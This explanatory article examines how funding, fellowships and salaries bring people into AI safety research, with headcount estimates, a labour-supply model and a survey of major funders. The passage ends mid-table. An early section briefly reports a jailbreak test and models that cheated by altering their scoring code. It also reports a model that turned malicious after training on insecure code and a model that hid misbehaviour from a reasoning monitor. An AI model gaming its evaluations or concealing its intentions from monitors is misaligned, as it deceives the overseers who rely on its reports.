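# How money and incentives bring people into AI safety research

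## What is AI safety research, and how do people get paid to do it?

AI safety research is technical and policy research that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its technical core is alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Researchers also test systems for dangerous abilities, design ways to contain systems that misbehave, and work out what laws and standards AI companies should have to follow. Donors, AI companies and governments pay for this work. Many of them want the field to grow, so they spend part of their money on finding, training and keeping people rather than on particular research results. Funders call this field-building.

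People disagree about how dangerous AI is. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a long guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, rates the argument for extreme risk as "strong but not decisive" and acknowledges that some people find it wholly unpersuasive. Who is right affects whether money used to recruit researchers is well spent, but not whether it can recruit them.

### What the researchers do

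Much of the work involves trying to make a model misbehave before its public release. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that defeat its safeguards across a whole class of requests. They found some for cyberattacks "within hours", according to *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the release. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the same model and reported that it cheated more than any other public model METR had assessed. 80,000 Hours quotes METR as saying that earlier models cheated by altering the code that computed their score or by getting the answers used to check their work.

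Other researchers run experiments on training. One group further trained a language model on examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, and produced text praising Hitler and recommending that AIs enslave humans, although nobody had trained it to do so. 80,000 Hours treats the result mainly as a sign of how little anyone understands about where a model's behaviour comes from.

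A third example is monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI researchers tried penalising a model during training whenever its written reasoning showed an intention to misbehave. The model continued to misbehave, but its written reasoning became a less reliable sign of it.

Policy research looks more like law or economics. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has written about how liability rules could push companies that create dangerous models to take precautions. Others study how governments might control access to the computing power that large models need, or what evidence of safety a developer should have to produce before putting a system into use.

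These projects need different things. Weil needs a salary and time. The insecure-code experiment needs a model that researchers can retrain and processors to retrain it on. Testing a model before its release requires the developer's cooperation, which a donor's money alone does not secure.

### Who employs them, and how the money reaches them

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the fullest recent headcount, lists 67 active technical organisations with a total of 604 full-time equivalents. (A full-time equivalent is one person's full working week, so two half-time researchers count as one.) Of the 604, roughly 90 are at large AI developers, about 50 in government, about 130 in university groups, and the remaining 330 or so at nonprofits and startups.

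The developers are the companies that build the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They pay salaries out of revenue and investors' money, and their safety staff work directly on models that outsiders may see late or only in part. Nonprofits such as METR (31 people on McAleese's list), Apollo Research (19) and Redwood Research (10) depend heavily on donations. A few startups work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. The largest is Goodfire, with 29 people. University research groups usually consist of a professor with doctoral students and postdocs. David Krueger's group at Cambridge has 15 people, and the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT has 10. Among governments, Britain has gone furthest in technical work, with 50 technical staff and 25 policy staff at its AI Security Institute. The European AI Office employs about 50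 people on policy.

Independent researchers have no employer and live on grants. They barely appear in the figures because McAleese counted by organisation. Only two of his technical entries are individuals listed by name.

All these people are paid in four main ways, which differ in who bears the risk that the research fails. With a salary, the employer bears it, because the researcher is paid the same in a bad year as in a good one. In return, the employer has a large say in what the researcher works on. A fellowship pays for a fixed period of research, usually with a mentor, and is often a way into the field. A grant funds work that a person or organisation has proposed and the funder has approved. One type, the career transition grant, supports people while they retrain for safety work or move into it. A prize is paid for a result, so entrants work at their own expense, and most may get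 nothing.

### A physicist's way in

A hypothetical physics student in the fourth year of her doctorate reads about the insecure-code experiment and wonders whether she could do similar research. She needs little money at this stage because the reading and several introductory courses are free. She already knows the mathematics and can program, but she has never trained a language model.

She first needs time to study machine learning, because her university stipend and her supervisor's grant both pay for physics. She can study in the evenings, which is slow, or take some months off to do it properly, but then she would lose her income while still owing rent. She also needs money for living costs, which rise if she has to move, because many of the programmes and employers are in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, both of which are expensive. A career transition grant would cover these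 months. Savings or help from her parents would too, but a field that leaves newcomers to rely on those will tend to recruit people who have savings or parents who can support them.

The student also needs computing power. She can run small experiments on a laptop or a few hours of rented processors, but repeatedly retraining a model of useful size, with controls, costs more than a student can comfortably afford. Her current supervisor knows about condensed matter, so she also needs supervision from someone who has done safety research and can tell her which questions are worth asking and which are already settled. People with that experience have little time to spare.

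Fellowships bundle these things together. MATS (2026), a nonprofit that runs one of the best-known, offered a ten-week programme in Berkeley and London from late September to early December 2026, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. It paid fellows $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and gave each an $8,000 monthly computing budget. Over ten weeks, that comes to a stipend of about $11,000 and about $18,000 for computing. MATS says it welcomes technical researchers with no background in machine learning, such as our physicist.

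People can also enter the field through structured programmes. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory of these programmes, shows that most of those it covers require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. Timing may be a bigger obstacle. Application windows are short and open only once or twice a year, and by October 2026 many of the coming winter's programmes had already closed applications. Candidates who miss a window have to support themselves for months until the next one.

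She may also fail to get in. In a December 2026 post, *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg reports spending some months applying for short research positions in AI safety, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". Garg then collected the projects on offer at four programmes and describes each as a bet by senior researchers on what the next people should learn. So the available mentors largely decide the newcomer's first topic.

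Suppose she gets a place in a fellowship, does well, and finishes with a paper. She still needs a job, and an employer must have the money to pay her. A company needs an approved post, a nonprofit needs a donor willing to commit for more than a few months, and a university needs a funded position. She may need a second grant to support herself between the end of the fellowship and her first day of work.

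Money given at one of these points does not pay for the next. A donor could double the number of fellowships and produce twice as many trained applicants for the same number of jobs. A nonprofit could also receive a large grant for salaries and find that no applicant can do the work.

### Shortage of money or shortage of people

People in the field call it funding-constrained when good people and projects go unpaid for lack of money, and talent-constrained when there is money but too few suitable people to use it. MATS calls the reduction of risk from powerful AI one of the world's most "talent-constrained challenges". This is compatible with Garg's string of rejections, because a field can turn away many beginners and still be badly short of people experienced enough to supervise them. The term "talent-constrained" doesn't by itself specify which kind of talent is scarce.

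The other term that matters for judging any payment is its counterfactual effect, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If the physicist would have retrained on her savings anyway, a transition grant helps her financially but doesn't add anyone to the field. If she would otherwise have gone to a hedge fund, the same grant may have brought a whole career into the field. Even then, if she takes a post that an equally good applicant would have filled, the field gains little unless that applicant also finds safety work.

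The same reasoning applies to the research itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, began as safety work but also makes products better. 80,000 Hours points out that commercial incentives may be enough to advance this kind of work, in which case extra effort brings the safety benefits only a bit sooner and also speeds up the development of more capable AI. A donor who funds the work would then be adding less to safety than it seems. A list of grants doesn't show this, because nobody observes what the recipients would have done without the money.

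### How many people there are

In 2022 McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. His September 2025 count was about 600 technical and 500 non-technical, or 1,100 in all. 80,000 Hours separately put the 2022 total at about 300 people.

McAleese searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool from Google, then settled on a number for each after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn presence and published work. He calls each final figure "an intuitive guess". Individual entries can be wrong. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese listed 30.

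The larger problem is who gets included in such a list. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the analysis, who works on technical safety in academia, objected that it counts only people at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. This leaves out a university researcher who studies language models and spends half the week on alignment, as well as one who works on safety full-time under another name. McAleese agreed. The analysis also overcounts in places. He counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a broad institute for the study of AI and society, but a staff member replied that perhaps a quarter of the work there addressed the risks in question. The academic commenter expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting.

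The counts behind the apparent doubling of technical staff between 2022 and 2025 use different lists of organisations, and the 2025 list includes some that existed in 2022 but were left out of the earlier count. Counting every organisation on the 2025 list that was already active in 2022, at its 2025 size, gives a 2022 total of 386 rather than 300. On that basis, the technical field grew by a little over half in three years. This probably understates the growth, because it assumes that organisations such as Anthropic had as many safety researchers in 2022 as in 2025. McAleese's fitted growth rate of 21% a year rests on the same assumption. One reader noticed that his figures for past years rise with each revision and suggested that the true current figure may be 50 to 100% higher than his estimate, or between 900 and 1,200 people.

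A newer count, which covers only the companies, appears in Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column that Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Olson asked four developers how many safety staff they had. When they declined to answer, she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese counted 85 technical people at the first three and had no entry for xAI. Glass.ai used a much wider definition that included people working on security or users' mental health, temporary fellows, and even participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Its figure for Anthropic alone was 119, against McAleese's 40. Anthropic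 still said that this "materially understates" the true number, but did not provide its own.

Looser estimates are higher. 80,000 Hours thinks that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks of all kinds. Todd, one of its co-founders, puts the number working on misalignment at "thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on his knowledge of the organisations involved. He also mentions newer estimates that 80,000 Hours had commissioned but not yet published.

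A still broader definition of safety makes the field much larger. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counted papers instead of people and included more than catastrophic risks. It found that safety made up about 2% of AI research, or some 30,000 papers over five years, according to Semafor's 2024 article *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. To produce that many, the 400 people in McAleese's estimate for 2022 would each have had to write about fifteen papers a year.

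The narrower definition is the relevant one for anyone trying to enlarge the field, and by that definition the field is small enough for a single programme to matter. A hundred new researchers who stay would add about 9% to a field of 1,100 people, or about 3% to a field of 3,000.

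## Why might more money mean less risk from AI?

The case for treating money as a lever on AI risk has four premises:

1. Research can reduce the risk.
2. More able researchers would do more of the research that reduces it.
3. Lack of pay or of posts keeps some able people out of the field.
4. Money can remove that obstacle soon enough to matter.

A donor who accepts all four claims should expect more money to produce more researchers, and more researchers to make the world safer. But people who agree that advanced AI is dangerous have disputed each claim.

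### Does more research mean less risk?

Optimists about alignment tend to see it as a hard but ordinary machine learning problem. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that researchers could do real science on it as models improved, and that almost nobody was trying. It compared about 300 technical safety researchers with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. It also counted about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff on the team for scalable alignment (methods meant to keep working as models become more capable). If the problem can be solved, a few hundred more researchers could make a large difference. But the field could be just as small if the problem were insoluble, so the argument depends on the claim that it can be solved.

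By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment research organisations, said in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that policy and communications would probably rank above research from then on. One of its aims was to make an agreement between major governments more likely. A donor who shares MIRI's view might still want to spend more, but on persuading governments rather than on machine learning experiments. Research findings also make people safer only if a developer or a government acts on them, which a grant to the researcher doesn't ensure.

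The best evidence that more research spending produces more results comes from other fields. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examined the major changes in the research budgets of five American federal agencies since the Second World War and found that increases in non-defence research funding raised innovation and business productivity in the long run, with implied returns of 140 to 210%. This supports the case for funding science in general, but AI safety has no counterpart to business productivity by which to measure its output.

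### How many researchers does a bigger budget buy?

Even if more researchers would help, a donor's money may add few of them. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from the identity that spending on research equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average wage. If the number of researchers is fixed, every extra dollar goes into wages, and an employer that receives a subsidy can hire more scientists only by taking them from other employers.

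Romer's fixed supply is the extreme case. A more general model lets the number of available researchers, N, rise with pay, w:

N = k · w^e

Here k is a constant and e is the supply elasticity, the percentage by which N rises when pay rises by one per cent. The total budget is B = wN. Rearranging the supply equation gives w = (N/k)^(1/e). Putting that into the budget shows that B is proportional to N^((1+e)/e), and so:

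- N grows as B^(e/(1+e))
- w grows as B^(1/(1+e))

The table shows what follows for several values of e.

| Elasticity e | Extra people if the budget doubles | Rise in pay if the budget doubles | Budget needed to double headcount | Cost of one more researcher, in multiples of current pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | No budget is enough | No budget is enough |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% | 8 times | 3 |
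| 1 | 41% | 41% | 4 times | 2 |
| 3 | 68% | 19% | 2.5 times | 1.33 |

The last column may look surprising, but it includes the cost of raising existing researchers' pay. In a field of 100 researchers who each earn $100,000, with e at 0.5, attracting one more person (1%) requires a 2% rise in pay. If everyone gets that rise, the existing researchers cost another $200,000 and the newcomer costs about $100,000, so the field pays about $300,000 for one extra researcher. A funder can spend less by paying only newcomers more, which is one attraction of fellowships and transition grants, but colleagues doing the same work tend to notice the difference in pay.

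If the field has 1,100 people, as McAleese (2025) estimates, doubling its total budget would add about 290 people if e is 0.5 and about 750 if e is 3. A donor who pays for a tenth of the field and doubles its own giving raises the total budget by only 10%, which adds about 3% to headcount if e is 0.5 and about 7% if e is 3.

### What happened to American scientists' pay

The values 0.5 and 3 are illustrations, not measurements of AI safety. The nearest evidence concerns American scientists and engineers. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) examined their wages when the federal government spent more on research. He pointed out that most research spending goes to salaries and that the supply of research workers responds only weakly to pay. Much of the extra money should therefore end up as higher wages.

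Goolsbee found that federal spending raised pay, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who did a lot of defence work. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that in his data, from 1968 to 1994, aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not. The contrast makes the result more convincing, because a general boom in engineering would have raised pay in both groups.

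Romer reports that federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, and that by Goolsbee's estimates this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. If the money paying each group had also grown by 11%, e in the model above would be about 0.7 for the physicists and 1.1 for the engineers. This conversion is rough because the 11% covers all federal research, but both values are much closer to the table's row for 0.5 than to its row for 3.

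Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well research subsidies work may be 30 to 50% too high. He also thought that the subsidies hurt employers who received none. A computer manufacturer without a federal contract had to match the salaries that defence contractors paid electrical engineers, and could then afford less research. A small safety nonprofit could face the same problem when a large donor funds higher salaries at another organisation.

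Later studies are more favorable to subsidies. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that a 10% increase in government-financed research led to a 5 to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. In a version of their abstract quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, they say that this reflected real growth in research employment, "not just higher labor costs". Both this result and Goolsbee's could be right, because Goolsbee was worried about employers elsewhere who compete for the same engineers. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch scheme that covered part of research workers' wages. When the covered share rose by 10%, wages rose by about 2%, and only slightly more in the long run. So some of the money went to higher pay there too,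 but apparently not most of it.

### How long the supply takes to respond

Goolsbee accepted that better pay would eventually draw more people into science, and the economic literature mostly supports this. *Workforce Trends in Computer Science* (Bound and Morales, 2016) summarises earlier research as showing that the supply of scientists and engineers is inelastic in the short run, because people need years to earn degrees, but quite elastic over a longer period. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) found American students' decisions to study engineering "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects.

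Higher pay drew more people into petroleum engineering, but this took a decade. In the early 2000s, a generation of American petroleum engineers was retiring just as oil prices and exploration rose sharply, and starting salaries jumped. According to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, American universities produced four times as many petroleum graduates in 2013 as in 2003, nearly all of them American students.

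AI safety might respond faster to more money. The field is tiny compared with machine learning, so it could grow a great deal by attracting a small share of machine learning researchers, who already have most of the skills. Its fellowships take weeks rather than years, and it can recruit abroad. According to Romer, US citizens earned about 8,000 American science and engineering doctorates in 1986 and about 10,000 in 1995, while the number earned by foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. But according to a National Academies publication on scientific labour markets, supply takes longer to respond when people have to retrain to change fields, as a physicist who has never trained a language model would.

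How much the delay matters depends on when dangerous AI arrives. The head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), thinks it may be soon. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (early September 2026), they cite experts who now expect transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes the world), possibly within the next few years.

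On that timetable, a fourfold increase that takes ten years comes too late, so a donor has to use the short-run elasticity. Coefficient Giving concludes that money is worth more now than in two years, because organisations need time to expand, hire and plan.

### What the model leaves out

The equations treat the whole budget as pay, but many safety researchers also need computing power. MATS, for example, allows 1.6 times as much for each fellow's computing as for their stipend. Suppose that each researcher's computing costs 1.6 times their starting pay, and that the price of processors doesn't rise when one small field buys more of them. Doubling the combined budget then adds about 43% to headcount if e is 0.5, rather than 26%, and about 84% if e is 3. Each researcher costs far more, but headcount grows faster because a smaller share of the added money goes to higher wages.

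Defenders of research subsidies made a similar point about laboratory equipment. Romer replied that equipment was only 5 to 7% of university research spending, and that a government that wanted more of it could subsidise it directly. His objection is weaker where computing costs more than the researcher. Donors can still follow his advice and pay for processors directly, which lets existing researchers run more experiments.

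The model also assumes that people can start work as soon as the pay attracts them, but newcomers first need training from mentors. If a field has 100 people able to supervise and each can take on five newcomers, it can train 500 at a time. Once those places are full, a higher stipend attracts more applicants without increasing the number who can be trained.

Finally, N is the number of researchers, regardless of how much each contributes, so someone who opens up a new line of work counts the same as someone who adds nothing. This may be the most serious omission, and it is central to a long-running argument in the field about whether money can buy alignment research at all.

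### "Have you tried hiring people?"

The 2022 post *Have You Tried Hiring People?* collected a long exchange from the comments of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, reportedly had $46 billion behind it. The post argued that if too few qualified people were applying to the movement's institutions, the institutions should raise salaries until enough did.

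Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI risk, said in the comments that researchers' time was scarce and money wasn't. Another commenter, Daniel Kirmani, asked why MIRI couldn't turn money into researchers' time by paying smart people very well. Kokotajlo said he found it a mystery too, but offered some possible explanations.

He argued that paying for results works when the results are easy to measure. Alignment results are hard to measure, so somebody who already understands the subject has to read each report, check it and listen to the case for its importance. Every new hire therefore takes up some of these experts' scarce time. He also thought that people are surprisingly unmoved by money. He had never heard of a stranger who thought the whole subject was science fiction but still turned up with a proof that extended MIRI's work and asked for a job, which he would have expected if a six-figure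 salary were enough.

He also suggested that talent is extremely unequal. Perhaps the best people are 100 times as productive as those at the 95th percentile, who are ten times as productive as those at the 90th, "or something like that". On these illustrative figures, a hundred people at the 90th percentile would together do a tenth of the work of one person at the top, so headcount could be a very misleading measure. That would be a reason to spend a great deal on finding and hiring a few people, and rather little on raising the total number.

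A commenter called Melvin had a less mysterious explanation, that MIRI was bad at recruiting. MIRI said on its website that it was hiring less than in recent years. It recommended that people attend a workshop before applying for a research fellowship. Another commenter, Froolow, spent ten minutes trying to find out how to attend one and found a list whose latest entry was from 2018. Applicants were also supposed to go to several meetings of a local MIRI group, which many countries didn't have, and to post original ideas on a forum, unpaid. Froolow suggested using a headhunter, at $50,000 to $100,000 per hire.

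Melvin and Froolow seem to have the stronger argument here. Kokotajlo's missing stranger is weak evidence about what money can do if strangers didn't know the money was available. One commenter, David Piepgrass, was startled to hear of six-figure salaries and said he might have signed up had he known. Romer had found the same obstacle in a much larger market. When his assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, none sent figures on what their graduates earned, while seven of ten business schools included them in the first packet.

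But Kokotajlo's point about measurement still holds. He had heard that Open Philanthropy once tried recruiting through LinkedIn without success, though he wasn't sure of the details. Kirmani proposed paying people to produce a lot of alignment research, reviewing a random sample and rewarding them according to its quality. That would save reviewers' time, but it still requires reviewers who can recognise good work. Kirmani also cited the Manhattan Project and Bell Labs as proof that gathering talented people and letting them work is often enough, but the Manhattan Project could test whether it had succeeded by setting off a bomb.

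### Can a donor tell good research from bad?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had described the general problem two years earlier in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020). Wentworth argues that Jeff Bezos, by this account the richest man in the world at the time, cannot buy a cure for cancer. Some way of spending a billion dollars would probably produce one in five years, and somebody may even know what it is, but Bezos cannot pick that person out from the thousands of others who claim to know, many of them sincerely. Wentworth concludes that money cannot buy expertise when non-experts "cannot distinguish true expertise from noise".

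If he is right, a larger budget can make things worse for the donor, because it attracts more applicants, including more who have learned to sound right, without making the donor any better at choosing between them. Hiring an adviser doesn't solve this, because the donor has the same problem choosing the adviser.

Some people think alignment is in this position. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quoted an exchange in which one participant said that present-day civilisation can't tell "whether or not alignment work is real or bogus". Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, replied that policymakers then also couldn't tell whether the people warning them that alignment is hard were right. The commenter also worried that apparent progress might come along and most people couldn't tell whether it was genuine.

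Donors can judge some AI safety research more easily than other research. When the UK AI Security Institute finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, anyone with access to the model can try it, so a donor can judge a team that does such work fairly well without understanding its methods. Research on systems that nobody has built yet is much harder to judge, because a theory may be elegant and mathematically correct but irrelevant to the danger. Funders who back only what they can check will get more work that can be tested on existing models, whether or not that is the kind most needed.

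### A shortage of talent as a reason to spend

Donations can still help when AI safety research is "talent-constrained", meaning that good researchers are scarce. A donor can pay to find and train more of them, and those efforts may themselves be short of cash.

Romer made the economic version of this argument. He thought the American government had erred by subsidising demand for scientists while ignoring supply. He proposed grants to universities to train more science undergraduates, national exams that would show what students had learned, and a new, better-funded graduate fellowship. The equivalent for AI safety is to pay for courses, mentors' time and transition grants before or alongside higher salaries for people already in the field. In the model, such spending raises k, the number of people available at any given wage, so headcount can grow without raising everyone's pay.

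Training programmes are not a complete answer to the shortage of experienced researchers, because those same researchers have to do the teaching, which leaves them less time for their own research. A programme is worth that time if enough of its trainees become good enough to teach others, which also takes time.

### How the shortage has changed

For some years before 2023, grantmakers told Wentworth that they had money left over after funding every project they found promising. The hard part was turning the extra money into new researchers through better recruitment or training. Within a month or two, the position reversed. Wentworth's *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* (2023) reported in July that one grant round, Lightspeed Grants, had received far more applications that showed basic promise than it could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which funded his own work, was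 also short of money. Wentworth said "now is your time" to people with a lot of money who had held back because the field didn't seem to need it.

He said he was passing on what grantmakers had told him in conversation, but other evidence supported it. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023), a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund put its shortfall that September at $450,000 a month for the next six months. Open Philanthropy said that a lack of opportunities had historically been the main limit on its spending on catastrophic risks, and that these areas had since matured.

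One commenter on Wentworth's post blamed FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in late 2022 eliminated a large donor. FTX money had started projects and encouraged people to join the field, and when it disappeared, those projects and people applied to the remaining funders. A commenter from the research nonprofit FAR AI said the organization could use more money. It would still rather hire someone above its hiring bar than have that person earn money elsewhere and donate it, but the choice was much closer than before.

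In the supply model's terms, qualified applicants were waiting for jobs at existing salaries in 2023. A donor could hire them without raising pay, so doubling the budget would nearly double the number of people at work until those applicants ran out. In 2021 no qualified applicants were waiting, so the same donor would have had to offer higher pay, search harder or train people. The two sides of the dispute were therefore partly describing different years.

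They were also overlooking a third shortage, of people to give out the money. Staff at Open Philanthropy told one of Wentworth's commenters that they had too few qualified grantmakers to make grants fast enough. Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, with a median of $239,000, while the smaller Long-Term Future Fund made 135, with a median of $19,000. This commenter suggested that a small grant may take about as much work to assess as a large one, so an established organisation might find it easier to get $1 million than an unknown individual would to get $10,000. Someone else objected that Open Philanthropy had also raised its bar for funding and cited a general lack of money, as a funder short of money would. Both shortages could have been real, and either could have led to the rejection of the individual's $10,000 proposal.

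The effect of more money also depends on seniority, much as it depends on the date. More beginners apply for fellowships than there are places, so funding more places brings in more beginners quickly. Experienced researchers take years to train unless they come from another field, and offering more pay to those already in AI safety mostly moves them between employers. Suppose that the elasticity of supply, e, is 3 for beginners and 0.5 for experienced researchers, and that donors double the pay budget for both. The number of beginners rises by 68% and the number of experienced researchers by 26%, so each experienced researcher has about a third more beginners to supervise.

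Funding had recovered by September 2026, and Coefficient Giving was on course to commit more than $1 billion that year to technical safety, security and field-building. It was encouraging its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. It still expected to turn down many good proposals so that it could concentrate on its most important bets, and it said its main constraint was its own staff's time. To make grants faster, it had cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant to two, including the one who investigates it. That eases the shortage of grantmakers but leaves more of the judging to each of them. It wrote of AI safety and biosecurity, the fields it was funding, "There are more promising projects than there are people to work on them."

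## Who has given the money, and how steady has it been?

A few very rich people have paid for most of the AI safety research not funded by AI companies or governments. Nearly all of them made their money in technology, and several have invested in the companies whose models the researchers study. Their giving has grown greatly since 2017, but the field lost one of its biggest donors within days in November 2022.

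### What the yearly totals count

Nobody publishes a consistent series of funding figures for the whole field. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement, estimated total AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million. 80,000 Hours put the 2019 figure at about $40 million, but counted only donors connected with effective altruism. Even people close to the field were unsure of the total. For 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million in his book *The Precipice*.

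Recent figures are more exact, but most describe one funder, Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives narrower figures for technical AI safety only, which rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

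Manifund's regularly updated *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives a third figure, $409 million for 2025. Manifund, a platform where donors can fund individual projects, added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks.

| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million | All AI safety spending (Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate) |
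| 2019 | About $40 million | Effective altruist donors only (80,000 Hours' estimate) |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Spending to reduce AI risk (Ord's range) |
| 2024 | $46 million | Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety only |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving, technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $157 million | Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety only |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving, technical safety, security and field-building |
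| 2025 | $409 million | Coefficient Giving, public grants from two funds (Manifund's sum) |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving, technical safety, security and field-building (its forecast) |

The safest comparison is within Coefficient Giving's three-year series, which shows roughly a sixfold rise from 2024 to 2026. The more than hundredfold difference between the first and last rows doesn't measure growth in funding, because the first row is an estimate for a whole field and the last is one funder's forecast.

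Even that probably overstates the growth in the money researchers can spend each year, because a commitment may cover several years. For example, Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. If a funder records such grants in full when it makes them, its total rises well before the recipients' budgets do.

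The growth seems to have surprised Coefficient Giving. In a letter published in March 2026, its chief executive warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because its staff might spend their time starting new organisations. Six months later, the part of its AI work covered by the $351 million figure was on course to nearly triple. This shows that people choosing a career can learn little about future budgets, even from the largest funder.

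### Whose fortunes they are

Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, started a foundation called Good Ventures with his wife, Cari Tuna, in 2011. Coefficient Giving grew out of the foundation's partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and has since tried to attract other donors. In 2025 it directed more than $1 billion to all causes. Other donors provided a little over $200 million of that, so about four fifths came from Good Ventures.

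Much of the outside money may never have reached AI safety. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, Coefficient Giving says that it raised more than $300 million from other donors over the last few years for global health and wellbeing. (Transformer is an AI news publication, and Coefficient Giving is its main funder.)

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The 2026 total is $64 million, and most of the increase comes from Moskovitz, who joined SFF's main round that year as a second funder. He is due to pay $29 million of the $63 million recommended in that round. Tallinn's share is $34 million, about as much as the whole fund gave in 2025.

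Longview Philanthropy directs money from other donors. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded it in 2018 to advise major donors. Its advisory service plans giving and recommends grants for people who give at least $1 million a year, and it also runs some funds of its own. According to Manifund, Longview directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure.

The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so how much it can give depends on what the company is worth. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models.

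Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit founded by four people in 2019. It funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, along with animal welfare and other causes. It also invests for profit, and under an earlier name, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, it was one of Anthropic's first investors.

The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries and says that none of them dominates. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Jan Beckers, the German technology investor who founded BIT Capital, runs a smaller operation with his sister Lisa. In September 2026 he committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund for individuals and young organisations. The siblings' foundation had already supported Apollo Research and others.

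### Pledged, approved and paid

Funders' announcements often mix pledges, approved grants and payments. A pledge is only a stated intention to give. An approved grant is one the funder has agreed to make, which may be paid in instalments. Researchers can spend the money only once the funder has paid it.

The OpenAI Foundation shows how far commitments can exceed payments. Manifund cites a September 2026 report in the trade publication Inside Philanthropy that the foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and approved agreements worth more than $750 million, but had paid out nearly $200 million. The foundation had said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by 1 November it hadn't published a list of them.

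The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund says that this plan "seems to have not materialized" and that the foundation has removed it from its website.

Funders can also reverse a favourable decision. On 30 September 2026 SFF published its recommended grants, which included one to John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who reported the 2023 shortage of money. Three days later it withdrew the recommendation, citing public statements by him that it found objectionable. SFF had by then paid him an earlier grant from a separate programme, but its funders would not pay the rest.

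Manifund's estimates for the main funders rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
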